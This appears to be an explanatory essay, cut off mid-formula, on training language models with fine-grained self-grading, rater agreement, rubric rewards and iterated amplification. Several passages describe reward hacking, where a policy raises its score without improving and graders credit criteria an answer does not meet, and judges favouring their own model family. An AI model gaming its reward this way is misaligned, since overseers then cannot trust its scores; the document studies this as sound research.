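# Fine-grained self-evaluation by AI systems in place of human feedback, and its use in iterated amplification with several rewards

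## What the proposal is and the ideas it rests on

Fine-grained self-evaluation trains a language model on grades it gives its own answers. The model writes an answer, then grades it in pieces (sentence by sentence, or step by step) or on separate qualities such as accuracy and completeness. A training algorithm uses these grades in place of human ratings. Iterated amplification is a 2018 scheme for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Combining the two gives a proposal for oversight in which each trained model helps grade its successor, and the grading is supposed to improve along with the models.

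### Learning from human feedback

The proposal builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most people first encountered through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as a method for goals that are hard to specify. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions and take it through four steps.

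1. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers and mark the ones they prefer.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). Under the usual assumption, the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training adjusts r until the formula fits the choices people made.
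4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its answers earn more reward. It maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from and β sets the price of drifting away from π₀.

The drift penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want. With enough optimization, a policy learns to raise its score without getting better, which is called reward hacking. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, so self-evaluation matters most where no such check exists.

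Suppose someone asks a model, "Does water boil quicker at high altitudes?" and gets this answer: "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes. This is because the boiling point drops as you climb. Pasta takes longer to cook up there too." *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) includes a two-sentence version of this answer, which a conventional reward model scores as a whole at −0.35. In the three-sentence answer, the first sentence is false, because water given the same heat boils sooner at altitude. The second is true and is evidence against the first. The third is true but perhaps irrelevant.

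None of that can be recovered from the reward of −0.35. In standard RLHF the reward attaches to the last token (a word or fragment of a word) and every earlier token gets zero, so it takes many samples for the algorithm to identify which words lowered the reward. This sample alone provides little basis for favouring the correct sentence over the false one. The judgement behind the number is also unclear. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, warns that annotators and AI judges tend to prefer longer or better-formatted answers regardless of content, and that helpfulness, accuracy, safety and style are combined into one score that the policy can learn to game.

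Grading by sentence and by quality looks like this. The pasta row extends Wu and colleagues' scheme to the extra sentence.

| Part of the answer | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It takes longer for water to boil…" | +0.3 | −0.5 | |
| "This is because the boiling point drops…" | +0.3 | +0.5 | |
| "Pasta takes longer to cook…" | +0.3 or −0.3 | +0.5 | |
| Whole answer | | | +0.3 |

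Now the training algorithm can make the false sentence less likely and leave the true one alone. Whoever sets the weights still has to decide how much the mistake should count, and whether it is acceptable that these grades add up to more than +1 for an answer that gets the question wrong.

### Three senses of "fine"

The table is fine-grained in two ways, and there is a third way in which it is quite coarse.

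Density is how small a piece of output gets its own score. The piece may be the whole answer, a sentence, a reasoning step, or a marked span of words. The number of criteria is how many qualities the grader scores separately. The rating scale may have two points (good or bad), ten points, or a continuous range. Wu and colleagues scored sentences and parts of sentences on three criteria, but their relevance and accuracy graders could only output "error" or "no error". They applied the weights of 0.3 and 0.5 after this grading.

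Developers can vary each of these without the others. In a separate experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues scored every sentence on toxicity alone, which is dense feedback with a single criterion. Nemotron Reward, a reward model covered in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), does roughly the opposite and predicts helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Math-Shepherd, also in the survey, combines density with a finer scale. For each step of a mathematical solution, a model completes the solution N times from that point, and the step's score is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. With eight completions, a step can receive nine different scores, all on one criterion.

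The literature's terms don't clearly distinguish these. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) lists density and granularity as separate dimensions and uses "granularity" to mean replacing a single score with scores on several criteria. In *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, the granularity of a preference is the size of what is being compared, from one action to a whole sequence of them. The claim that "finer feedback helps" is therefore ambiguous unless the kind is specified. For example, scoring the boiling-water answer 4 out of 10 instead of "bad" is finer feedback in one sense, but it doesn't identify the false sentence.

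### How much of a "self" is doing the grading

In the closest form of self-evaluation, a model grades its own answers with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) it used to write them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), for example, the current model writes candidate answers and grades them in response to a judging prompt, which produces the preference pairs that train the next model. In a slightly more distant form, the grader is an earlier version of the policy, as when developers freeze a copy to use as the grader and keep training the original. A more distant grader is a different model from the same family, such as a large Llama grading a small one. The most distant is an unrelated model from another developer.

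Strictly speaking, a model evaluates itself only when the grader has the same weights or is an earlier version of it. Much of the published evidence on biased model judges concerns looser relations, and it is easy to apply those numbers to self-evaluation by mistake. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by one large model, then had large models judge the students. The judges were either the model that wrote the training answers, a model related to it by descent, or a model from the same family. The closer the relation, the more the judge favoured the student. But even when the judge had written the training answers, it was grading a student's text and never its own. The effect also depended on the models. With Mistral-7B students, the average bias score was 23.6% when the two judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and −0.1% when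 they were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of open-weight models, again with no judge seeing its own output. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other judges. Judges also favoured text to which they assigned a high probability, and accounting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. A model assigns a high probability to its own output more or less by construction, so one would expect strict self-evaluation to show at least as strong a bias, but the study did not measure this.

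### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how much repeated judgements, or judgements by different graders, agree. Validity is how well a judgement tracks the quality it is meant to measure. A grader that changes its verdict between runs on the false sentence "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes" is unreliable, while one that calls it true every time is perfectly reliable but wrong. Consistent errors are more worrying in self-evaluation, because whatever led the policy to write a false sentence is still in its weights when it grades that sentence.

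Awuni and colleagues found both kinds of problem in their experiment. When they swapped the order in which a judge saw two answers, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs. Random choice would change it in 50%, so the judges were to some extent following position. Anyone who used only one order could have missed this, since the verdicts might have looked consistent. Averaging over both orders cancels the position effect, but it did not remove the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. That preference also remained after the researchers controlled for blind human verdicts on the same answers.

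More repetitions would not have exposed that preference either. Finding a consistent error requires a source of judgement from outside the training loop, such as human labels, answers that a program can verify, or an unrelated grader.

### Amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification is meant for tasks where no person can judge the answer at all. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems. In the amplification step, an overseer splits a question and hands the parts to copies of a model, which lets the overseer do more than they could alone. In the distillation step, training produces one fast model that reproduces what the slow combination did, and copies of that model are used in the next round. OpenAI's *Learning complex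 goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person could split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the ways the two might interact. The scheme assumes that people can make such splits and can do the smallest pieces themselves, such as deciding whether one line of a log file is suspicious. The 2018 experiments covered five toy algorithmic tasks, with an algorithm in place of the human and no reward function, so training on several rewards is an addition to the original idea. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists iterated amplification among the proposed ways to extend human judgement, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also relies on reducing questions that are too hard to supervise to ones that people can hopefully supervise.

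### The proposal as four claims

Put together, the proposal is a chain:

1. Feedback on the parts and separate qualities of an answer trains a better model than one overall verdict does.
2. People cannot supply such feedback consistently, or in the quantity that training needs.
3. Models can.
4. Repeating the cycle, with each trained model helping to grade the next, extends oversight to work that people cannot judge.

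Direct experimental evidence supports the benefit of finer feedback, though the margin is modest. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to compare the overall quality of answers from two models. The annotators preferred the model trained on fine-grained feedback in 30.5% of cases and the model trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. The policy was T5-large, which is small and old by current standards, and people provided all the feedback on its answers.

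People can give some kinds of fine-grained feedback. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed more about specific kinds of error than about which answer was better overall, although they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. Both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per question. Smaller pieces are not always easier to judge, however. *AI Alignment* cites a 2017 study of simulated robots in which people judged longer stretches of behaviour more consistently than short ones. The stronger argument for replacing human feedback is the volume and difficulty of the work. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still counts extensive human annotation among the costs of learning from reward models, and Yang and colleagues point out that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning traces grow longer. Spending more doesn't help once outputs are too hard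 for people to evaluate, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that raters may then reward whatever looks good on the surface.

Wu and colleagues ended by asking whether GPT-4 might supply the fine-grained feedback. Developers have since built many models that grade their own outputs, but "in place of human feedback" overstates their independence. Yang and colleagues put them on the boundary between reusing human standards and doing without human evaluation, because many still depend on human-written prompts, human-defined grading formats or an initial round of supervised training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that people often disagree with AI feedback, with rates as high as 10%, 22% and 46% in the three studies it cites. These rates don't show which side was wrong, and people may well be wrong on hard tasks.

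The claim about repetition is the hardest to accept, because it requires a model's grades to contain information that its answers did not. The boiling-water answer shows how that could happen. If a prompt simply asks whether the first sentence is true, the model may repeat its mistake. If separate prompts ask at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres, and whether a pan of water reaches a lower temperature sooner, the same model may answer both correctly, and together those answers contradict the sentence. Splitting the question then produces a better verdict without changing the model's weights, and distillation can train the next model on that verdict. People could check this result by experiment. For work that nobody can check, iterated amplification depends on what *AI Alignment* calls its crucial assumption, that errors do not keep accumulating from one round to the next. A grader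 that gives seven scores for three sentences could introduce an error in any of the seven.

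## How finely to divide the feedback, and where human raters stop agreeing

People agree poorly about exactly which words are wrong, quite well about which sentences are wrong, and usually less well about which of two whole answers is better. This only partly supports the idea that human feedback gets less consistent as it gets finer, which is part of the case for replacing human raters. Agreement also depends on what people are judging and how they are asked, and some of their disagreement is worth keeping.

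### Two raters, 300 answers

To train their reward models, Wu and colleagues built QA-Feedback, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, relevant Wikipedia passages, and answers written by a small model. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, highlighted any text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any claim that the passages contradicted or failed to support. They also marked information in the passages that the answer should have included. For 300 of the answers, two different workers did the annotation.

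The workers' low agreement on exact boundaries partly reflects different ways of marking the same mistake. In the boiling-water answer, one worker might highlight "longer" and another "It takes longer for water to boil", which exact matching counts as a disagreement. The researchers therefore checked whether both workers had found the same kind of error somewhere inside a larger unit. Workers agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was missing anything. Wu and colleagues then trained each reward model to score the corresponding unit. The workers still marked spans, so only the training labels became coarser.

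Raw percentages like these can mislead, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If each rater marks a share p of the units as errors, then pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and guessing gives about 0.

Wu and colleagues did not publish kappas, but their other figures allow an estimate. Their training data for the factual reward model had 1,600 sentences with an error and 3,411 without, so p is about 0.32. Chance agreement is then 0.32² + 0.68² ≈ 0.56, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.82. The same calculation for all three judgements gives:

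| Judgement | Unit | Raw agreement | Share with an error | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 50% | 0.66 |
| Factual error | Sentence | 92% | 32% | 56% | 0.82 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 75% | 63% | 0.60 |

The first two kappas are approximate because the researchers filtered the training data before these counts, dropping irrelevant spans shorter than five words and leaving out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance. If the real rate of factual errors were 20%, for example, kappa for that judgement would be 0.75.

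Correcting for chance agreement matters more as the units shrink, because most small units contain no error. Suppose two raters each mark one word as wrong in a 65-word answer, but they pick different words. They agree on 63 of the 65 words, or 97%, but not on which word is wrong, and kappa is slightly below zero.

Completeness is the coarsest of the three judgements. It has the second-highest raw agreement in the table but the lowest kappa, so agreement didn't simply fall as the feedback got finer. The study can't isolate the effect of unit size, because the published figures pair each criterion with only one unit. Sentence-level factual judgements may have done well because facts are easier to agree on than completeness, whatever the unit.

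The conditions also favoured agreement. Wu and colleagues chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualification task, and kept sending them feedback as they worked. The workers could see a human-written reference answer. "Factual" meant consistent with the passages in front of them, which is much easier to check than whether a claim is true. I expect lower agreement from untrained users checking claims against their own knowledge.

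Wu and colleagues give no figure for the lower agreement they found on overall preferences, but other datasets suggest what it might have been. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for two large collections of human preferences. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.47 for four annotators choosing between pairs of long answers. These studies used different tasks, raters and versions of kappa, so the gap between their figures and the 0.60 to 0.82 above is only weak evidence that raters agree less on overall preferences.

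How well reward models learned the labels also provides indirect evidence. Wu and colleagues' completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, against 57.2% for the model trained on overall preferences. They take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous, which may be right. The gap may also reflect how the labels were made, since a program derived the completeness comparisons from the workers' corrected answers, while people gave the overall preferences directly. Labels computed by a program are likely to be more regular, and so easier to predict.

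### Scores and choices give different winners

A finer rating scale raises a separate problem. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared two ways of collecting an overall judgement. Some people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and others saw two answers and chose the better one or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat an answer rated 4, and compared the two sets of choices on 500 pairs.

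The two methods gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5 did both jobs on 42,000 pairs, the figure was 58%. (The paper's introduction swaps these two numbers, but its tables give them this way round.)

In most of these conflicts, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. People's ratings and choices produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, and GPT-3.5's did so in 8.9%. But agreement was only slightly better than chance. Given how often each method produced ties and wins, people's ratings and choices would be expected to match in 33% of pairs by chance. They matched in 40.6%, which gives a kappa of about 0.11. For GPT-3.5, kappa is about 0.06.

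Separate groups of 13 people did the ratings and the choices, so some of the conflict could come from the people and not the method. This can't explain GPT-3.5's inconsistency, since the same model did both. Bansal and colleagues also tried a third method, in which annotators saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. These ratings conflicted with the ratings of single answers in 58% of 500 comparisons. Seeing another answer seems to change what people look for, even when the scale stays the same. In one pair, the people choosing between the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while the people rating each answer alone marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

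The conflict also affects training and evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing between answers, the choice-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the choice-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained model gained 5. Changing only the form of the test could therefore change which reward model a developer judges to be better.

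### Ratings with no opinion behind them

All of this assumes that raters have a judgement to report, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that they often don't. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were close to uncorrelated. He called these answers non-attitudes, meaning that people had no opinion but answered anyway. Related research found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so changing the wording can change the answer.

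Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, and found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. In one case, an annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed preferences, a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54. That reply could pass for balanced or evasive, depending on the rater's mood. Four more cases looked like task errors, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

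These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent. They also inferred the causes from the content, without asking the annotators. They counted a score for a greeting as a non-attitude largely because they could not think of a preference it might express.

Changes in wording also affected people's ratings. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent and found that 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The rate was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives,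 which suggests that the inconsistency depends on what people are judging.

Annotator inconsistency can also change the final labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so inconsistency was not just noise that cancels out. However, I am wary of treating the filtered labels as correct.

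Inconsistency was measured by how much a person's ratings varied within a harm theme, not by whether they rated repeated items the same way. Someone who draws sharp distinctions between prompts on one theme could therefore look less consistent than someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

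### Disagreement worth keeping

A rater can also be consistent and still disagree with other raters. Zhang and colleagues studied two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators compared each pair of answers. Not counting cases where the preferences were all slight, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

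The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one for each. Length and level of detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer took 356 words while the other took 53. Unclear prompts contributed to 20% of the MultiPref cases and 22% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 14% and 24%. This classification is also the researchers' reading of the texts, and they agreed moderately with one another about the causes, with kappas just under 0.6.

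If most disagreement comes from taste, a majority vote discards information. Zhang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on majority labels from MultiPref. It gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning on pairs where annotators broadly agreed, and 80% on pairs where they were divided. Its confidence did not reflect the disagreement, so a policy trained on it would be pushed toward the preferred answer about as strongly in both cases. Training on every annotator's label lowered the averages to 67% and 66% but did not separate them. Having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, improved its ability to tell divided pairs from agreed ones. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.16.

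### Training on spans that raters don't agree about

CH-Wang and colleagues found that feedback on exact spans can be useful for training even though raters can't reproduce it. Their annotators read pairs of long answers from Llama-3.1-8B, highlighted the parts they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. When all four annotators worked on the same 100 items, their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible.

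The researchers gave the spans to the original model as editing instructions, rather than training a reward model to predict them. The model rewrote the disliked parts one at a time, and each version of the answer served as a better example than the one before. In comparisons judged by people, the model trained on these edits scored 1634 on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head wins, against 1465 for the model trained on the annotators' choices between whole answers. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 73% of the time. The uncertainty is large, though, with a 95% interval for the gap of 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to winning about 51% to 81% of comparisons.

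The spans worked here because this use doesn't require annotators to agree. Annotators did not have to mark every fault, so one might object to a vague opening and another to a wrong date. Both could be right, and fixing either fault improves the answer. A reward model trained on the same marks would receive contradictory labels, because the opening would count as a fault in one annotator's copy and as acceptable in the other's.

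The experiment doesn't show that finer feedback alone caused the gain, because the edited answers also gave the model something better to imitate than either of its original answers. Choosing between whole answers can't provide that. Marking spans, giving reasons and choosing a winner took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than choosing a winner alone, presumably because raters spend most of the time reading.

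### Why raters disagree, and what to do about it

These studies point to several causes of disagreement, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Two raters can find the same fault but highlight different words, because the exact boundaries of a mark are arbitrary. One remedy is to label the whole sentence or clause that contains both marks, as Wu and colleagues did. Another is to show one rater's marks to a second rater and ask whether they are reasonable. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that their annotators would have endorsed many marks they had not made themselves.

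Two people who think an answer is equally good may give it different scores, such as a 5 and a 7. In Bansal and colleagues' study, human raters gave many answers a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5 gave a 7 less than 5% of the time. Developers can adjust scores for each rater's average and spread, describe each point on the scale with examples, or ask a yes-or-no question. Asking raters to compare answers also avoids the problem, but it may change which qualities they attend to.

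Raters can disagree because a criterion is vague. "Helpful" might mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each rater will apply their own meaning consistently. Developers have to ask raters how they understood the criterion, or check whether particular items divide groups of raters who otherwise agree. They can then split the criterion or write a rule for the difficult case. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 sub-sentences in QA-Feedback where the relevance model contradicted the human label, and in all 20 the disagreement was about whether some background information was relevant. Their instructions told workers to count background as crucial if the reference answer used it, but that rule doesn't help when there is no reference answer.

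**Fatigue and inattention.** One PRISM annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same reply, which only repeated the user's question. The 47 probably means that the annotator hadn't read the reply. Shorter sessions and attention checks should help, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating even 5% of items would provide a partial check. Screening people in advance is less promising, since demographic, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. Inattention doesn't fully explain the inconsistency either, because PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks.

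Raters sometimes disagree because their tastes or values differ. Better instructions can hide these differences but can't resolve them. Either the reward model should represent the spread of opinion, or the developer should openly choose a policy, such as keeping answers to simple questions short, and write it into the criterion.

Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of fatigue, but it also hides real differences in values, so developers need to know which of these is causing disagreement before they average. They can test this by giving the same person the same item twice. If the two answers conflict, the person may be tired or have no settled opinion. If the answers match but differ from other people's, the cause is more likely to be the criterion, the scale or the person's values.

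### Choosing the grain

Larger units lose information, so they are not automatically safer. If 32% of sentences contain a factual error, and errors occur independently, then about 85% of five-sentence answers contain at least one. A yes-or-no label for whether an answer contains an error would usually be "yes", and would hardly distinguish an answer with one error from an answer with four.

A reasonable rule is to let raters mark whatever they notice, then choose the unit separately for each criterion. The developer can collect exact spans from two or more raters, compute chance-corrected agreement for spans, clauses, sentences and whole answers, and train on the smallest unit where agreement is good enough for the purpose. There is no natural threshold, but Wu and colleagues trained successfully on labels with kappas of very roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The rating scale should have no more points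 than raters can reproduce when they see the same item again. If agreement is poor at every size, the developer should look at the criterion or at whether people's values differ. Spans used only as editing instructions can be useful without agreement.

For the boiling-water answer, this means scoring factual accuracy by sentence and completeness once for the whole answer. Relevance is harder to score because raters could easily disagree about whether the sentence about pasta belongs, and dividing it further would not help them agree. Someone has to decide whether a person who asks about boiling water also wants to hear about cooking.

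## Having a model grade its own work by criterion and by step

Once someone has decided whether an answer about boiling water should include the sentence about pasta, a model can apply that decision to everything the policy writes. The developer turns each criterion into a question with a checkable answer, then gives the grader the policy's output and any relevant evidence. The grader writes its reasons and a verdict, often several times, and a formula converts the verdicts into a reward. Published methods differ in how they carry out these steps and in how closely the grader is related to the policy. Few of them are self-evaluation in the strict sense.

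### Writing the questions

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a detailed policy on how a chatbot should respond to unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as whether it contains a short apology, criticises the user's morals, or complies with any part of the request. In their experience, language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they rate a response against the whole policy. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and tuned the grading prompts against those labels. Narrow statements weren't enough to make a weak model grade accurately. The largest grader matched 93.6% of the labels, but the smallest matched only 43.8%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

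When a criterion is vague, graders fall back on their own assumptions. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some human annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no help to a user in another country. A model told only to choose the less harmful response could make the same mistake.

Criteria that ask for two things at once also often cause grading errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines 53,447 cases in which a grader newly credited a criterion and three stronger models all rejected the credit. In 32.9% of the cases, the criterion required several elements and the answer lacked at least one. In 21.1%, the answer was only on the right topic, and in 17.9% the grader inferred a claim that the answer never made. These errors suggest splitting "gives the boiling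 point and explains why it falls" into two questions, and replacing "discusses the boiling point" with "says that the boiling point falls with altitude".

Splitting a grade into separate questions works badly when the parts only matter together. If an answer recommends a drug without mentioning a dangerous side effect, two separate questions would give it half credit, though it may deserve none. Mu and colleagues dealt with this by also defining classes of response, such as "ideal", each of which requires some statements about the response to be true and others to be false. They multiplied the grader's probabilities that each requirement was met. Suppose an ideal refusal must apologise, must decline and must not be judgmental, and the grader gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 that a response meets these requirements. The class "ideal" then gets 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68, before rescaling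 so that the classes add up to 1. A response that is certainly judgmental gets zero for "ideal", however well it does otherwise. The multiplication treats the three judgements as independent, which they probably aren't.

### A fixed rubric, or one for each prompt

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the same 16 harmlessness principles for all prompts. A model chooses the better of two answers according to one principle, drawn at random for each comparison. Many of the principles overlap, and a single preference model learns from all the comparisons, so the method produces one harmlessness score rather than one for each principle. Bai and colleagues judged this score more robust than one based on a single principle. The training data for helpfulness still came from human comparisons.

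For UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 give each of 255,864 answers separate scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score means. In other prompts, GPT-4 critiqued each answer, suggested improvements and gave an overall score.

A fixed list of criteria needs writing and checking only once, and its scores are roughly comparable across prompts. But a general standard for truthfulness can't specify which facts an answer about altitude should contain, and some criteria won't apply to some prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Reflective Feedback (RLRF)*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compromised by defining eight qualities, including factuality, logical correctness and readability, and having the grader select the three most relevant to each instruction and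 rate the response on those.

Recent rubric-based methods use new criteria for every prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own list of weighted criteria. The criteria can be very specific. For example, a rubric for the boiling-water question could include "says that water boils sooner at high altitude", and the grader would only have to check whether the answer says this, without knowing whether it is true.

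Grading by criterion shifts the difficulty to writing the rubric. If the policy writes its own rubric and has learned the false claim that water takes longer to boil at altitude, that claim becomes a criterion, and training rewards every answer that repeats it. Rubrics written in advance can also miss faults that only appear as the policy changes, which is why some of the work that Mahmoud and colleagues cite revises rubrics during training.

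### What kind of verdict to ask for

A yes-or-no verdict is the easiest to check, because a person can answer the same question and compare. Mahmoud and colleagues used binary verdicts throughout. Lee and colleagues used three levels (success, moderate and failure) because they wanted to know whether an answer met a standard rather than where it fell on a 10-point scale. Longer scales suit qualities that vary by degree, such as helpfulness, but each point needs a definition.

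Binary questions can still give a continuous score. Mu and colleagues limited their grader to answering "yes" or "no" and used the probability it assigned to each word. However, this probability measures the grader's confidence that a quality is present, not how much of it is present. A clear but half-hearted apology might get 0.95, while a sincere one in confusing language might get 0.6.

Comparing two answers avoids having to define what a 4 out of 5 means, but it can't show that both answers are bad. Turning comparisons into scores for single answers also usually requires another model. Bansal and colleagues found that the choice between ratings and comparisons can change which answer wins.

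Cui and colleagues combined the two approaches by showing GPT-4 four answers to the same prompt together and asking it to score each one. They then trained one reward model on the average of the four criterion scores and another on the overall scores, adding the same human data to both. Across four datasets of human preferences, the model trained on criterion scores picked the preferred answer 71.0% of the time, and the model trained on overall scores did so 69.9% of the time. Most of the difference came from one dataset, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. The gain may not come from separating the criteria, because GPT-4 saw only one answer at a time when it gave the overall scores.

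The developer must also choose between asking about all the criteria in one call to the grader and making a separate call for each. Lee and colleagues put all their rubrics into one prompt and read the three ratings from the last sentence of the reply. This takes only one call per response, but the grader's earlier ratings are part of the text it continues from, so a low rating for accuracy could lower the rating for readability. Mu and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each statement and used between 13 and 18 statements per response, depending on the kind of request. Separate prompts prevent one verdict from influencing another and let a developer reword one question without affecting the rest. However, they require many more calls. If a policy generates eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, 15 questions per answer means 1.2 million calls.

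### Evidence first, then reasons, then the verdict

Lee and colleagues tested their grader with and without reference material. On school-level maths problems, the grader could tell right solutions from wrong ones when it had the correct answer, while an ordinary preference-based reward model could not. On biographies, the grader did poorly without the relevant Wikipedia article, especially on the least factual texts, and the preference-based model did better. Reference material probably matters even more when the grader shares the policy's weights, because it then also shares the policy's false beliefs.

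A language model produces each word based on the words before it, so asking for reasons before the verdict lets the model use them to reach the verdict, rather than only to justify one it has already given. Bai and colleagues found that reasoning first made their larger models significantly more accurate on 438 test comparisons. Averaging over five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly further.

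But reasoning made the model's probabilities less useful as training labels. A model has usually named the answer it prefers by the end of its analysis, so it gives that answer a probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because without the limit the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

This limit sharply reduces the reward gap for confident labels. Under the usual preference formula, a label p corresponds to a target gap of log[p/(1 − p)] between the two answers, which is 3.9 for a label of 0.98 and 0.4 for a label of 0.6. The limit therefore stops overconfident verdicts from producing very large differences in reward, but it also gives a clear case and a fairly close one the same label.

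Mu and colleagues avoided the problem by not asking the model for reasons, which kept the probabilities of "yes" and "no" usable. A developer who wants both reasons and a graded score can sample the reasoning several times and use the fraction of "yes" verdicts as the score. Four "yes" verdicts out of five give a score of 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.18.

Even when a model's reasons are readable, they may not be what improves its answer. Before the comparison stage of Constitutional AI, a model critiques its own answer against one of the principles and then rewrites it. Bai and colleagues found that critiques from their largest model often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, yet the rewritten answers were generally less harmful. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewrite, large models did about as well.

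### Turning verdicts into rewards

Mahmoud and colleagues describe a common formula for rubrics. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The verdict gₖ is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

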